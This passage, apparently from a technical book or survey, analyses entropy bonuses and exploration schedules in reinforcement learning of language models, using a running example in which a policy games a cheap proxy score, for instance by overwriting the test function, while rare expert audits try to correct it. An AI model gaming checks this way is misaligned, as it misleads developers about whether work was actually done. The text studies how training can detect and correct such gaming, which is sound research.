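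Ronald Williams and Jing Peng proposed the entropy bonus in 1991 for small networks trained by policy gradient. A3C, a 2016 algorithm that learned to play Atari games, used it to discourage early convergence on a poor deterministic policy. Soft actor-critic, a 2018 method popular in robotics, treats high entropy as part of the goal, and a later version adjusts the bonus's weight, β, during training. The evidence for a bonus is less clear in language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that developers have had strong results both with and without one.

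### The optimum under a fixed bonus

For a fixed reward, the best policy has a simple form. Differentiate Σ π(b) r(b) − β Σ π(b) log π(b) with respect to each probability, subject to the probabilities summing to one. At the optimum, r(b) − β log π(b) is the same for every behaviour, so

π(b) ∝ exp(r(b)/β)

With two behaviours, the log-odds of one over the other equal the gap in reward divided by β. A small β gives a nearly deterministic policy, and a large one gives a nearly even split.

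In the earlier two-behaviour example, the wrong behaviour A has a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 0, and the right behaviour B has a proxy score of 0.5 and a true reward of 1. Before any audit, the odds of A over B settle at exp(0.5/β). If training then used only the true reward, the odds of B over A would settle at exp(1/β). The policy produces eight outputs per step, and the expert audits one in 1,000.

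| β | Share of B before any audit | Average steps per audit of B | Share of A after full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67% | 18,700 | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 1,650 | 0.67% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 465 | 12% |
| 1 | 38% | 331 | 27% |

The last column shows how often a policy with a fixed bonus still chooses A, the wrong behaviour, after the reward has become entirely correct. At β = 0.5, the expert sees B fairly often, but the policy still chooses A 12% of the time. Because the true gap is twice the cheap gap, the final odds of A are the square of B's odds before the audits. A developer who wants B to keep 10% of the outputs needs a β of about 0.23 and ends up with A at 1.2%, which may be acceptable. If the cheap gap were larger than the true one, keeping B at 10% would leave A with a much larger final share. Lowering β once the audits have corrected the reward removes the remaining errors,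 but the developer has to judge when to do so.

The bonus also strengthens audits of A, since their effect on the log-odds is proportional to 1 − π(A), which the bonus raises. An audit lowers the log-odds of A by about 1.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 67 at β = 0.5. A change of 67 far overshoots the optimum, and the policy would return extremely slowly because the bonus's effect, like the reward's, is proportional to π(A)π(B), which would then be close to zero. The shares in the last column therefore assume much smaller steps than the earlier hand calculation.

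### How strong a bonus must be

The calculation above has one optimum for each β, and the starting policy affects only how long training takes to reach it. That changes when the reward depends on the policy, as it does in majority voting, where an answer scores well because the model already gives it often. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how much exploration such a reward requires. It models one problem with n possible answers and follows the average update.

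Their simplest case has a closed form. The reward for answer i is p_i, the probability that another sample agrees with it, so the average reward is S = Σ p_i². Exploration is a term of strength c that pulls every probability toward 1/n. The logit of answer i then changes at the rate

p_i (p_i − S) + c (1/n − p_i)

Suppose one answer leads with probability M and the others share the rest equally, with probability y each. Subtracting the two rates shows that the leader's logit pulls away from the others at the rate (M − y)(M + y − S − c). A little algebra turns M + y − S into n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M), so the leader gains ground exactly when

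c < n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M)

The right-hand side is 1/n when all answers are equally likely and rises to n/(4(n − 1)) when the leader holds half the probability. With ten answers, these values are 0.1 and 0.278. If c is below 0.1, almost every run settles on a single leading answer. If c is above 0.278, every run returns to the uniform policy, even from a nearly deterministic start. Between these values, the outcome depends on the leader's starting probability. At c = 0.2, for example, a leader that starts with 20% loses its lead, while one that starts with 30% grows to 76%.

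Hwang and Hwang use *prevention* for the entropy bonus strength needed to keep a spread-out policy from collapsing, and *release* for the strength needed to free a collapsed one. Prevention requires the least strength early, when few other samples agree with the leading answer, so it earns little extra reward. With ten answers, the required strength c is 0.178 when the leading answer is at 20%, 0.233 at 30%, and the full 0.278 at 50% or more. For a developer whose audits start late, this favours adding exploration at the beginning of training, before anyone has noticed a problem.

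For an entropy bonus in place of the uniform pull, the prevention threshold is again 1/n, but release becomes relatively harder as the number of answers grows:

| Possible answers | Prevention threshold | Release threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.311 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.193 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.144 | 9.2 |
| 256 | 0.004 | 0.117 | 30 |

These figures are for the agreement reward. Strict majority voting, with ten answers and groups of 16, needs a uniform pull about four times as strong to prevent collapse, so a coefficient tuned for one reward can fail with another. The thresholds also help explain why a penalty for moving away from the original model barely delayed collapse in the majority-voting runs of He, Zuo and colleagues. Hwang and Hwang calculate that a common setting of that penalty, 0.001, is more than 300 times too weak to prevent collapse, though their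 comparison treats a whole answer as one choice rather than a series of tokens. In their model, raising the sampling temperature changes the speed of collapse but does not prevent it.

### The effect of GRPO's normalisation

The learning rate does not change these thresholds, because it scales the reward and the exploration term equally. GRPO usually divides only the reward term by the standard deviation, which shifts the thresholds.

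Hwang and Hwang show this with a different bonus, c times −log of an answer's share of the group, which is larger for rarer answers. Near collapse, a typical informative group of eight has seven copies of the leading answer and one other. The leading answer gets a vote reward of 1 and a bonus of c · log(8/7), while the other gets no reward and a bonus of c · log 8. The rare answer has the higher total if c · log 7 > 1, or c > 0.514. If the algorithm adds the bonus after the division, the division increases the reward about threefold but leaves the bonus unchanged. The threshold is then 1.554 for a collapsed policy and roughly 1.4 for a spread-out one.

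They tested the thresholds on a small language model answering ten-option questions with a single letter, using group sizes from 8 to 64 and adding the bonus either before or after the division. All 16 runs at 0.8 times the predicted threshold collapsed, and none of the 16 runs at about 1.2 times did. The agreement is unusually precise for a theory of this kind, but all 64 questions shared parameters and mostly settled on the same letter, so each run counts as one observation, not 64.

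GRPO also adds an ordinary entropy bonus after the division. In the two-behaviour example, the cheap scores in a group with seven As and one B have a standard deviation of 0.165, so dividing by it increases the gap between A and B from 0.5 to 3. With groups of eight and β = 0.5, B then makes up about 0.5% of the outputs instead of the 27% predicted by the simple formula, and the expert sees B once in 24,000 steps instead of once in 465. A developer who used that formula to choose β would greatly overestimate how well the bonus protects B.

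### Keeping right answers among the samples

In the most realistic test, Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by majority voting on 128 competition problems from MATH-500. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on about half of them. Training lasted 200 steps, and at each step the model generated eight solutions to each of 16 problems. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of its samples.

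Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems collapsed, depending on the random seed. A rare-answer bonus of 0.6, added before the division, cut this to 0% to 2%. The same bonus added after the division left it at 62% to 77%.

| | Average accuracy (%) | Most common answer right (%) | At least one right in 32 (%) | Right after selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4 | 53.7 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
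| Trained without a bonus | 48.1 | 50.4 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| Trained with a bonus of 0.6 | 36.5 | 51.8 | 71.0 | 56.9 |

*Results from Hwang and Hwang, averaged over six seeds after training. In the last column, a separate reward model picks one of 32 answers.*

The bonus preserved right answers on many problems where ordinary training lost them, but it eliminated nearly all of the gain in average accuracy. That gain overstated the improvement, because the trained model had mostly learned to repeat its most common answer, which was right slightly less often than before training. When a selector chose among 32 samples, the untrained model beat both trained versions. On these problems, the bonus limited the damage from a bad reward but did not make the training worthwhile.

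A random audit judges one output, so its chance of finding a right answer is the average accuracy, which was 37% with the bonus and 48% without it. But the bonus kept more problems from collapsing onto a wrong answer, after which no number of audits will find a right one to reward. The bonus coefficient also had to be chosen carefully. At 0.8, two of three runs had an average accuracy of 24%, and the third stopped giving answers in the required format and wrote until it hit the length limit.

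### Why a bonus cannot identify the right answer

An exploration term that treats all answers alike cannot make a trailing answer overtake a leading one. Hwang and Hwang prove this from symmetry. If two answers had exactly the same probability at some moment, the average update would change both equally, so they would remain equal from then on. The equations of motion also determine the past, so the two must always have been equal. An answer that starts behind can therefore never draw level.

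The proof covers uniform smoothing, entropy bonuses and rare-answer bonuses, but only when the reward also treats the answers alike, as majority voting does. It does not apply to the two-behaviour example, where the cheap score prefers A to B. The formula exp(r/β) gives a less favourable result for that example, because A ends up more likely than B at any β, even if B was more likely at the start. *SAGE* (2026) makes the same point about training with a penalty for departing from the original model, where an entropy bonus changes how sharp the policy is without directing it toward any particular output.

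Real training runs can depart from the average update because sampling noise and parameters shared between problems can reorder answers. In the single-letter test, some collapsed questions did switch to a different letter. But neither source of reordering tends to favour the right answer. In the MATH-500 runs, the model's most common answer changed from wrong to right on 15% of the initially wrong problems with the bonus and on 10% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A bonus can therefore keep B available for the expert to find, but only the audit shows that B is better.

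### Coefficients in practice

Developers have found it hard to choose β for language models. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of open reasoning models trained on mathematics and code with a modified GRPO. In an early comparison, a β of 0.005 kept entropy higher than 0.001 did and gave higher test accuracy, which suggested that a stronger bonus was better.

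A later sweep on a partly trained seven-billion-parameter model contradicted this. With coefficients of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model broke down, sooner for the larger coefficients. With 0.0001, entropy still fell toward zero. If any constant worked for that model, it was between 0.0001 and 0.0005. The right value also depends on the data. In two runs with identical settings and a coefficient of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another. He, Liu and colleagues therefore adjusted the coefficient during training instead of keeping it constant.

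*What Broke & Why* describes similar trouble with a search agent, a four-billion-parameter model that answers questions by calling a retrieval tool. The agent's entropy collapsed without a bonus, and its developer, Verma, reports that two further versions with an entropy bonus also failed. The larger bonus drove the agent into incoherent noise. The book is inconsistent about the smaller one, with one summary saying that the pressure toward collapse returned and another that entropy exploded more slowly. Verma concludes that a global bonus has no stable setting, because the bonus is constant while the pressure toward collapse changes during training.

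Two failed runs cannot establish that no setting works, and the claim is false for a fixed reward without normalisation, since every β has a stable optimum. The explanation is more plausible for GRPO, because the strength of the reward relative to the bonus depends on how the scores vary within each group, which changes throughout a run. When every output in a group gets the same score, only the bonus still affects the update, so He, Liu and colleagues discard such groups.

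Once a model has learned to game the proxy score, every output in most groups passes the check. If a developer keeps these groups, the entropy bonus spreads the policy unopposed until outputs begin to fail. Some of the new outputs might be B, but nothing ensures that. If the developer discards the groups, the bonus no longer applies to the prompts where the policy has settled.

### More token entropy without more behaviours

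The two-behaviour formula measures entropy over behaviours, whereas a language model's bonus usually measures entropy over tokens. The two are related by an exact identity:

H(text) = H(behaviour) + Σ_b π(b) H(text given b)

The bonus weights both terms equally, but the second can grow far more. A program of 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.1 per token has a total entropy of 100. Moving from always choosing one behaviour to an even split between A and B adds 0.69. The model could earn the same bonus by raising its entropy per token from 0.1000 to 0.1007, while every program still games the test. This may be one reason why Jia and colleagues saw no lasting benefit from rewarding entropy for 500 steps.

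The bonus also favours behaviours with many possible wordings over those with few, regardless of which is right, and nonsense has the most wordings. If the bonus acts on whole texts, the optimum gives each text a weight of exp(r/β), so a behaviour's share is proportional to that weight multiplied by the number of different texts that carry it out.

*TRE* (2026) identifies this as the main reason why bonuses that work in games and robotics fail in language models. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, while a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000, nearly all of them wrong in any context. Suppose one token has a reward of 1 and the other 150,000 have 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the good token only 13% of the probability. At β = 0.05, it gives the good token 99.97%. Even then, a response of 1,000 tokens has only a 73% chance of containing no bad token,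 and a response of 10,000 tokens has about a 5% chance. The models that Skywork trained often write answers of that length. In *TRE*'s experiments, a coefficient of 0.0001 gave clear gains on a horizon of 32 steps and none on a horizon of 512.

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the gradient of the entropy term, and finds that the misplaced pressure grows with response length times vocabulary size. It also shows a bonus with β = 0.05 pushing a policy to a uniform distribution over tokens. He, Liu and colleagues suspect the same cause for the instability that remained when they adjusted the coefficient automatically but made four updates per batch.

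A token-level β large enough to preserve behaviour B would make the text unreadable. In the two-behaviour example, β = 0.1 kept only 0.67% of the outputs on B, yet the same value applied to single tokens would produce gibberish. Values that keep text readable, around 0.001 or less, would give B no meaningful protection against a cheap-score gap of 0.5.

The rare-answer bonus avoids the problem by counting final answers instead of tokens. That requires a rule for deciding when two outputs are the same, which is easy for a boxed number but hard for a program. Two programs that overwrite the test function in different ways would count as two rare answers, and both would receive the bonus. The alternative is to keep the token-level measure but apply it only at certain positions. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points out, high entropy is concentrated at a small share of the positions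 in a response, so a bonus spread evenly over all tokens falls mostly on positions where the next token is already nearly determined.

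## Targeted entropy control and exploration schedules

Several newer methods change the update only for the few tokens that account for most of the lost entropy, instead of applying a uniform bonus. They all use the score as given, so their value when audits are rare depends on which behaviours keep their probability, but published results mostly report only how much entropy remains.

### Clip-Higher

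*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced Clip-Higher. GRPO usually clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one at 0.8 and 1.2. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one unchanged. If a token starts at 1% and gains as much as the limit allows from every batch, it reaches 50% in about 22 batches under the usual limit and 16 under the raised one.

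The tokens that the usual upper limit constrained had an average probability below 0.2. Raising the limit kept entropy from collapsing in a 32-billion-parameter model and increased accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 36% to 38%. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, also found that the change helps maintain entropy.

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained on random rewards gained or lost entropy depending on the lower and upper clipping limits. A change in entropy therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the task.

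Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *STARE* that Clip-Higher does almost nothing with one update per batch, because the ratio is still close to 1. With several updates per batch, clipping also limits what the model learns from audits. Once the first update has moved a token's ratio past a clipping limit, that token has no effect on later updates, however large the expert's correction.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

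These two methods measure each token's contribution to the covariance that lowers entropy:

c_i = (log π_i − average log π) · (Adv_i − average Adv)

Clip-Cov randomly selects some of the tokens whose c_i lies between 1 and 5 and removes them from the update. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the standard share as 0.02% of all tokens, or about 100 in a batch of 512 responses with 1,000 tokens each. KL-Cov ranks the tokens by c_i and penalises changes to the probabilities of the highest-ranked ones.

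A short calculation suggests that, at low entropy, Clip-Cov mostly spares unlikely tokens in penalised outputs. If average entropy is 0.3, the average log-probability is about −0.3. Even a completely certain token is only 0.3 above that average, so it needs an advantage above 3.3 to reach a value of 1. A token with probability 0.01 in an output with an advantage of −1 has a value of 4.3. Sparing such tokens should help when audits are rare, because a right answer that the cheap score undervalues is often an unlikely output with a negative advantage, but Clip-Cov spares very few tokens.

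Results with Clip-Cov vary widely. In *What Broke & Why*, the search agent's entropy had collapsed in earlier versions, but with Clip-Cov it stayed in a band that drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64, and the agent became more accurate on questions that need only one lookup. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov solved 60.8% of the MATH-500 problems at step 3,600 but 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with an answer in the required format had fallen from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then, most updates contained no difference in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on, and the model never recovered.

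The same comparison gives little support for using entropy to measure success. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy among the three-billion-parameter models, and KL-Cov had the best among the seven-billion-parameter models. Another method drove entropy close to zero early on and still solved 61% of the MATH-500 problems at three billion parameters and 71% at seven billion.

### STARE

STARE uses a token's *surprisal*, −log π, which is high for unlikely tokens. When the batch's average entropy is below a target of 0.3, Luo and colleagues take the outputs with positive advantage and multiply the advantages of the 10% of their tokens with the highest surprisal by W = 1.1. A two-sided version also multiplies the advantages of the most surprising tokens in penalised outputs by 0.9.

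Their analysis explains why such a small change can be enough. Let Λ be the net downward push on entropy from all N tokens in a batch, and Γ the upward push from the surprising tokens in rewarded outputs. Per unit of step size, entropy changes by

−(1/N) [Λ − (W − 1)Γ]

so it stops falling when W reaches W* = 1 + Λ/Γ. Λ is only a remainder, because the upward and downward pushes would cancel on average if every output had the same advantage. Under their assumptions, Λ/Γ shrinks in proportion to one over the response length.

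Suppose Λ is 2 and Γ is 100, so that W* is 1.02. As entropy falls, surprising tokens become rarer in the next batch, which lowers Γ. If Γ drops to 10 while Λ stays at 2, W* rises to 1.2, and a weight of 1.1 no longer stops the decline. When W is above W*, entropy rises, surprising tokens become more common, and W* falls. As with the entropy bonus, preventing a collapse therefore takes a smaller weight than reversing one.

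The experiments fit this account. Without the entropy target, a weight of 1.01 slowed the decline in entropy, 1.05 made entropy grow steadily, and 2 made it diverge. With the target, every weight from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near 0.3. In the longest comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 5,000 steps. Under an improved version of GRPO, entropy approached zero and AIME accuracy peaked at around step 1,000. Under STARE, AIME accuracy was highest at the end of training. STARE averaged 54.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, and the improved GRPO averaged 49.1%. Luo and colleagues also list lower scores for DAPO and KL-Cov, taken from other papers.

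These runs generated 512 outputs per step. At one audit per 1,000 outputs, an expert would have judged about 510 outputs before entropy ran out under GRPO, and about 2,560 by the end of the STARE run. The extra audits help only if the policy still produces the right behaviour. In the two-behaviour example, the cheap score ranks the wrong behaviour A above the right behaviour B, so B has a negative advantage in any group that contains both. The default version of STARE would then preserve variety among the A outputs. The two-sided version would also weaken the push against B, but only by a tenth and only on B's most surprising tokens.

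### Steering the whole entropy curve

Entrocraft, introduced by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, is cruder and more forceful. It compares the current batch's average entropy with a set range. It discards every output with a positive advantage when the average is below the range, and every output with a negative advantage when the average is above it. Otherwise, it keeps all outputs.

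In a group of eight outputs where six pass, GRPO gives each pass an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73, so the average is zero. If entropy is too low, only the two failures remain and the average becomes −1.73. Penalising high-probability outputs spreads the policy out, so entropy returns to the target range within a few steps.

They used this control to compare three entropy targets while training Qwen3-4B-Base on about 400,000 mathematics problems: a constant 0.5, a linear decline from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, and a cosine-shaped decline between the same ranges. Training with the constant target became unstable after 200,000 problems, and accuracy dropped. Training stayed stable with both declining targets, and the linear one did slightly better. The explanation is that failures become scarce as the model improves, so late attempts to raise entropy depend on a handful of outputs. But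 the constant target was also far above the level where the other two ended. A constant 0.2 might have been stable as well, so the comparison does not show that the decline itself helps.

| Method | MATH-500, 100K problems | 300K | 400K | AIME 2025, 100K problems | 300K | 400K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2 | 75.6 | 76.6 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Clip-Higher | 76.0 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
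| Clip-Cov | 76.5 | 79.7 | 77.5 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Entrocraft, linear decline | 76.9 | 79.3 | 79.9 | 13.1 | 14.8 | 16.2 |

*Average accuracy in percent after training on the given number of problems.*

Clip-Cov led on MATH-500 at 300,000 problems, then lost two points as its entropy rose sharply. Small gaps in the table mean little, since plain GRPO scored 9.9% on AIME 2025 here but 8.9% in another of the paper's comparisons.

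Entrocraft would need to let audited outputs bypass its filter before anyone used it with rare audits. When entropy is low, the filter discards all outputs with positive advantages, including a right answer that an expert has just found and rewarded. When entropy is high, it discards the penalty for a cheat that the expert has just caught. The filter also can't adjust entropy once every output passes the automated check, because no output then has a negative advantage.

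### Entropy explosion

Clip-Cov's late failure was an *entropy explosion*, in which the policy becomes so random that training stops making progress. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a milder case in Qwen3-8B-Base with Clip-Higher. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, then stayed high and erratic after step 100 while accuracy levelled off. Most of the entropy growth came from outputs with negative advantages. Lowering the upper clipping limit did not end the plateau. The best setting, 1.26, raised AIME 2024 accuracy by about one point, while 1.20 lowered it by seven.

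Wu and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a quantile of the group's rewards instead of the average that GRPO subtracts. For pass/fail rewards, this quantile is always 0 or 1. At their default setting, it is 0 if at most 60% of the group passes and 1 otherwise. If three of eight outputs pass, those three get a positive advantage and the five failures get zero. If six pass, the two failures get a negative advantage and the passes get zero. About 80% of all outputs end up with an advantage of zero.

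A proof for small updates shows that a higher reference level makes an update raise entropy more or lower it less. A level of 0 on hard problems therefore protects most strongly against entropy explosion, and a level of 1 on easy problems protects most strongly against collapse. With Clip-Higher, the change raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 39.7% to 48.2%, while the share of problems solved within 16 attempts barely changed (71.2% to 71.6%). It added 3.6 points on top of Clip-Cov and nothing on top of KL-Cov.

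Entropy explosions can recur in agents. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models on household tasks in a text simulation and on shopping at a simulated website. Entropy first fell as the models learned the format for actions, then rose sharply, subsided, and rose again. They propose that interference between similar outputs causes this cycle. Right and wrong action sequences have similar internal representations, so an update that penalises a wrong sequence also makes right ones less likely. The likely, valid sequences lose probability and the policy flattens. As its outputs become more varied, they interfere less, so the right ones regain probability and the policy narrows until the cycle repeats.

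During the eruptions, the models repeated sentences and chose product attributes that did not appear on the page. These faults persisted into the calmer periods because sequences containing them could still end in a correct result and earn a reward. Auditors would want to catch these errors, but a large correction could also strengthen the interference, since a penalty of −999 on one sequence would make every correct sequence that resembles it less likely.

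The remedy, SEAL, trains a small classifier to tell right sequences from wrong ones by their internal representations, which pushes the two groups of representations apart. It raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B on the shopping task from 77.0% to 80.1%, and that of a run with a small Llama model from 0% to 79.7%. But SEAL needs a label for every sequence. With rare audits, most labels would come from the proxy score, and the classifier would learn to group wrong sequences that score well with right ones.

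### Training on few labelled problems

Expert effort can also be scarce because few problems have answers at all. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (ACL 2026), Liu, Hu and colleagues trained models on only 32 problems in medicine, physics or programming. Entropy fell much further than with 1,000 problems, as the models quickly overfitted to a few responses.

HEAL adds 384 general common-sense questions, favouring those that the model gets right about half the time and that produce many uncertain tokens. It also adds a second reward, based on the entropy at every token of a response. HEAL compares this sequence for each response to a target problem with the sequences for other responses. The response earns an extra point if its closest match is a response to a general question rather than to another target problem.

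| Training data and method | Medicine | Physics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 target problems | 44.7 | 36.2 | 39.2 |
| 32 target problems | 41.7 | 32.3 | 34.6 |
| 32 target and 384 random general problems | 42.0 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| Entropy bonus, same data as HEAL | 42.8 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Clip-Higher, same data as HEAL | 42.6 | 34.5 | 39.2 |
| KL-Cov, same data as HEAL | 44.0 | 35.6 | 38.6 |
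| HEAL | 44.7 | 37.2 | 41.3 |

*Average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base in percent, from Liu and colleagues.*

General questions alone helped little, and most of the improvement came from the extra reward. The entropy bonus eventually made entropy explode. Liu and colleagues say that 32 problems with HEAL match or surpass 1,000 without it, but in medicine this holds only for the smallest model. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 50.8% using 32 problems with HEAL and 56.7% using 1,000 without it, while a Llama model reached 46.4% and 63.9%, respectively.

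The extra reward is also as large as the reward for a right answer, so a wrong answer with the favoured entropy pattern gets as much reward as a right answer without it. The extra reward is itself a score that is easy to compute but has its own error, and it would need auditing like any other.

### Annealing and temperature

Developers often *anneal* the entropy bonus, lowering its weight β during training, to remove the errors that a permanent bonus causes. Annealing works if the reward is correct by the time β falls. If the proxy score still dominates, annealing only determines when the collapse happens. In the two-behaviour example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 before any audit has arrived cuts B's equilibrium share from 27% to 0.67%.

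When a date is fixed in steps, the number of times the expert sees B by then also depends on how many outputs each step produces. At a β of 0.5 and one audit per 1,000 outputs, the expert sees B about once in 500 steps of eight outputs, and about 69 times in 500 steps of 512 outputs.

Developers can also raise the *sampling temperature*, T, which divides every logit before the model picks a token. Suppose the choice between A and B depends on one early token, and B has a probability of 1%. A temperature of 2 raises this to 9%, while 0.7, which Liu and colleagues used for their Qwen models, lowers it to 0.14%. But the temperature also affects every other token. Suppose that at another position one token is suitable and 1,000 unsuitable ones have a probability of one in a million each, or 0.1% in total. A temperature of 1.2 would only double B's probability, but it would raise the unsuitable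 tokens' total tenfold, to 1%. At a temperature of 2, that total would reach 50%. Changing the temperature also means the outputs no longer come from the policy being trained, so the update would need reweighting to stay unbiased.

### A minimum probability for every behaviour

Of these schedules, a sampling floor gives the strongest guarantee. Chung and colleagues train one policy and generate outputs from another, which must give every behaviour a probability of at least ε_t at step t. The second policy can meet this requirement by sometimes picking a behaviour uniformly at random and otherwise following the policy being trained. The algorithm divides each update by the probability of sampling that behaviour under the second policy, which keeps the expected update correct.

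They prove that the natural policy gradient, which can otherwise settle permanently on an inferior behaviour, then converges to the best one in probability, provided that

t · ε_t² → ∞

The condition comes from comparing the lead of the best behaviour's logit with the accumulated random error. The logit pulls ahead by a constant amount per step on average, so its lead after t steps is proportional to t. A single update can be as large as 1/ε_t, so the accumulated error is of the order of √t/ε_t. The lead outgrows the error if √t · ε_t grows without limit, which is the same condition. A constant floor satisfies it, as does one that shrinks like t^(−1/3), but not one that shrinks like t^(−1/2) or faster.

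The proof allows noisy rewards within fixed bounds, so it covers the corrected reward at any audit rate. It requires a single best behaviour but permits ties among the wrong ones. The bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the largest reward, so auditing one output in 1,000 instead of all of them makes the bound about a million times larger.

The floor is impractical for text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10^5176 texts of 1,000 tokens, so an equal probability floor for each would be too small to matter. A floor on single tokens would ruin the text. If the model picks a random token 1% of the time, only about one in 23,000 responses of that length contains no random token. The correction would give that response a weight of about 23,000 and nearly all the others a weight close to zero. A floor is feasible only over a short list of behaviours that the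 developer can recognise and request, for instance with different prompts, so it can't cover behaviours nobody has thought of.

### A schedule that counts audits

None of the training experiments above used rare audits. In the runs with Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, STARE, Entrocraft, quantile advantages and SEAL, a program scored every output. HEAL used few labelled problems, but a program scored every answer to them. The schedule below is therefore inferred from the calculations, and nobody has tested it.

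The corrected reward of one output has a variance of about e²/ρ, where e is the cheap score's error on that output and ρ is the audit rate. The average over M outputs of the same kind has a variance of e²/(ρM). Since ρM is the expected number of audits of that kind, n, the standard error is

e/√n

The number of steps and the batch size affect this only through n. For two kinds of behaviour with n audits each and a true gap of g, the gap exceeds two standard errors once

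n ≥ 4(e_A² + e_B²)/g²

In the two-behaviour example, the proxy score is wrong by 1 on A and by 0.5 on B, and the true gap is 1, so n is 5. If B were better by only 0.2, with the same errors, n would be 125. The approximation is rough for small counts, so ten is a more sensible minimum than five.

This suggests holding exploration steady until the expert has judged about n outputs of every live kind, then lowering β or the entropy target. The expert can keep count by noting the kind of each audited output. If an audit turns up a new way of gaming the test, its count starts at zero, and exploration stays up, or goes back up if it has already been lowered, until that count reaches about n.

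The definition of *live* needs a cutoff, because rare kinds of output take too long to collect enough audits. If each step produces N outputs and a fraction ρ of them are audited, a kind with share q takes n/(ρNq) steps to collect n audits. With 512 outputs per step and one audit per 1,000 outputs, ten audits of a kind that makes up 1% of outputs take about 2,000 steps. At a share of 0.01%, they take about 195,000 steps, many times the length of DeepSeek-AI's run, so the schedule can't protect behaviours that rare.

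The schedule also fails if one audit can eliminate a kind of behaviour before the count is complete, as in the three-behaviour example, where a single penalty on A left almost nothing but C. The step size must be small enough to prevent this. The exploration must also preserve different behaviours, since more varied wording would leave B just as rare. The schedule suits errors that recur across problems, such as overwriting the test function. When every problem has its own wrong answer, each would need its own n audits, which no realistic audit budget covers.

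## Recovering a policy that has already settled

Exploration schedules can't help a developer who discovers the gaming only after the policy has settled. Audits that start this late face three obstacles: the updates have become very small, the policy rarely produces the better behaviour, and long training may have made the network harder to change. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place.

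### Why late audits have little effect

In the two-behaviour example, each extra nine in the wrong behaviour's share (going from 99% to 99.9%, for instance) made recovery take about ten times as long. Something similar holds for language models. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero when rewards hardly vary across the policy's outputs for that prompt. Large swings in the corrected reward do not help, because they average out. Optimisers that rescale the whole batch's gradient do not solve the problem either, because the settled prompts still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

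Even with exact gradients, recovery can be very slow. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* reports a simulation in which a badly initialised policy stayed near an inferior behaviour for about eight million steps. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains that the policy can trap itself. Suppose an expert judges every output and gives partial credit. Of the policy's outputs, 98% are a mediocre answer worth 0.5, 1.9% are failures worth 0, and 0.1% are the best answer, worth 1. The expected update raises the mediocre answer's logit by 0.0088α and the best answer's by only 0.0005α, where α is the step size. The best answer therefore loses probability until failures are less than about twice as common as it is. Under pass/fail judgements, a policy that has settled on a wrong answer does not face this trap, because nothing scores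 worse than a wrong answer.

Mei and Osband's remedy weights each term of the update according to its advantage times its surprisal, which favours rare successes. They prove that, for a limiting version, the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the best behaviour. When audits are rare, though, this method would depend on the expert happening to see a rare success.

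The second obstacle is that such successes are rare, and ordinary training can make them rare even when the score has no errors. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that training models on their own samples mostly reinforces solutions to problems they could already solve, and that this interferes with other problems until the models can no longer solve them. In *Scaling Up RL*, sampling at a higher temperature delayed the fall in entropy but did not prevent it.

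The third obstacle is a loss of *plasticity*, the network's ability to keep learning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a four-billion-parameter model, one trained on worked mathematics solutions for 2 passes through the data and the other for 32, before both received the same reinforcement learning. Token entropy was 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. The 32-pass model began reinforcement learning with a slightly higher average benchmark score (10.0% against 9.1%) but finished with a lower one (14.9% against 17.0%). Its gradients were larger throughout, yet its weights changed less, so vanishing gradients cannot explain the result.

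The overtrained model was repaired by averaging its weights equally with those of the original base model, then resetting the neurons that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. This lowered its score to 5.4% at first, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 17.5%. For a larger model trained on agent tasks, overtraining lowered the score by only about one point.

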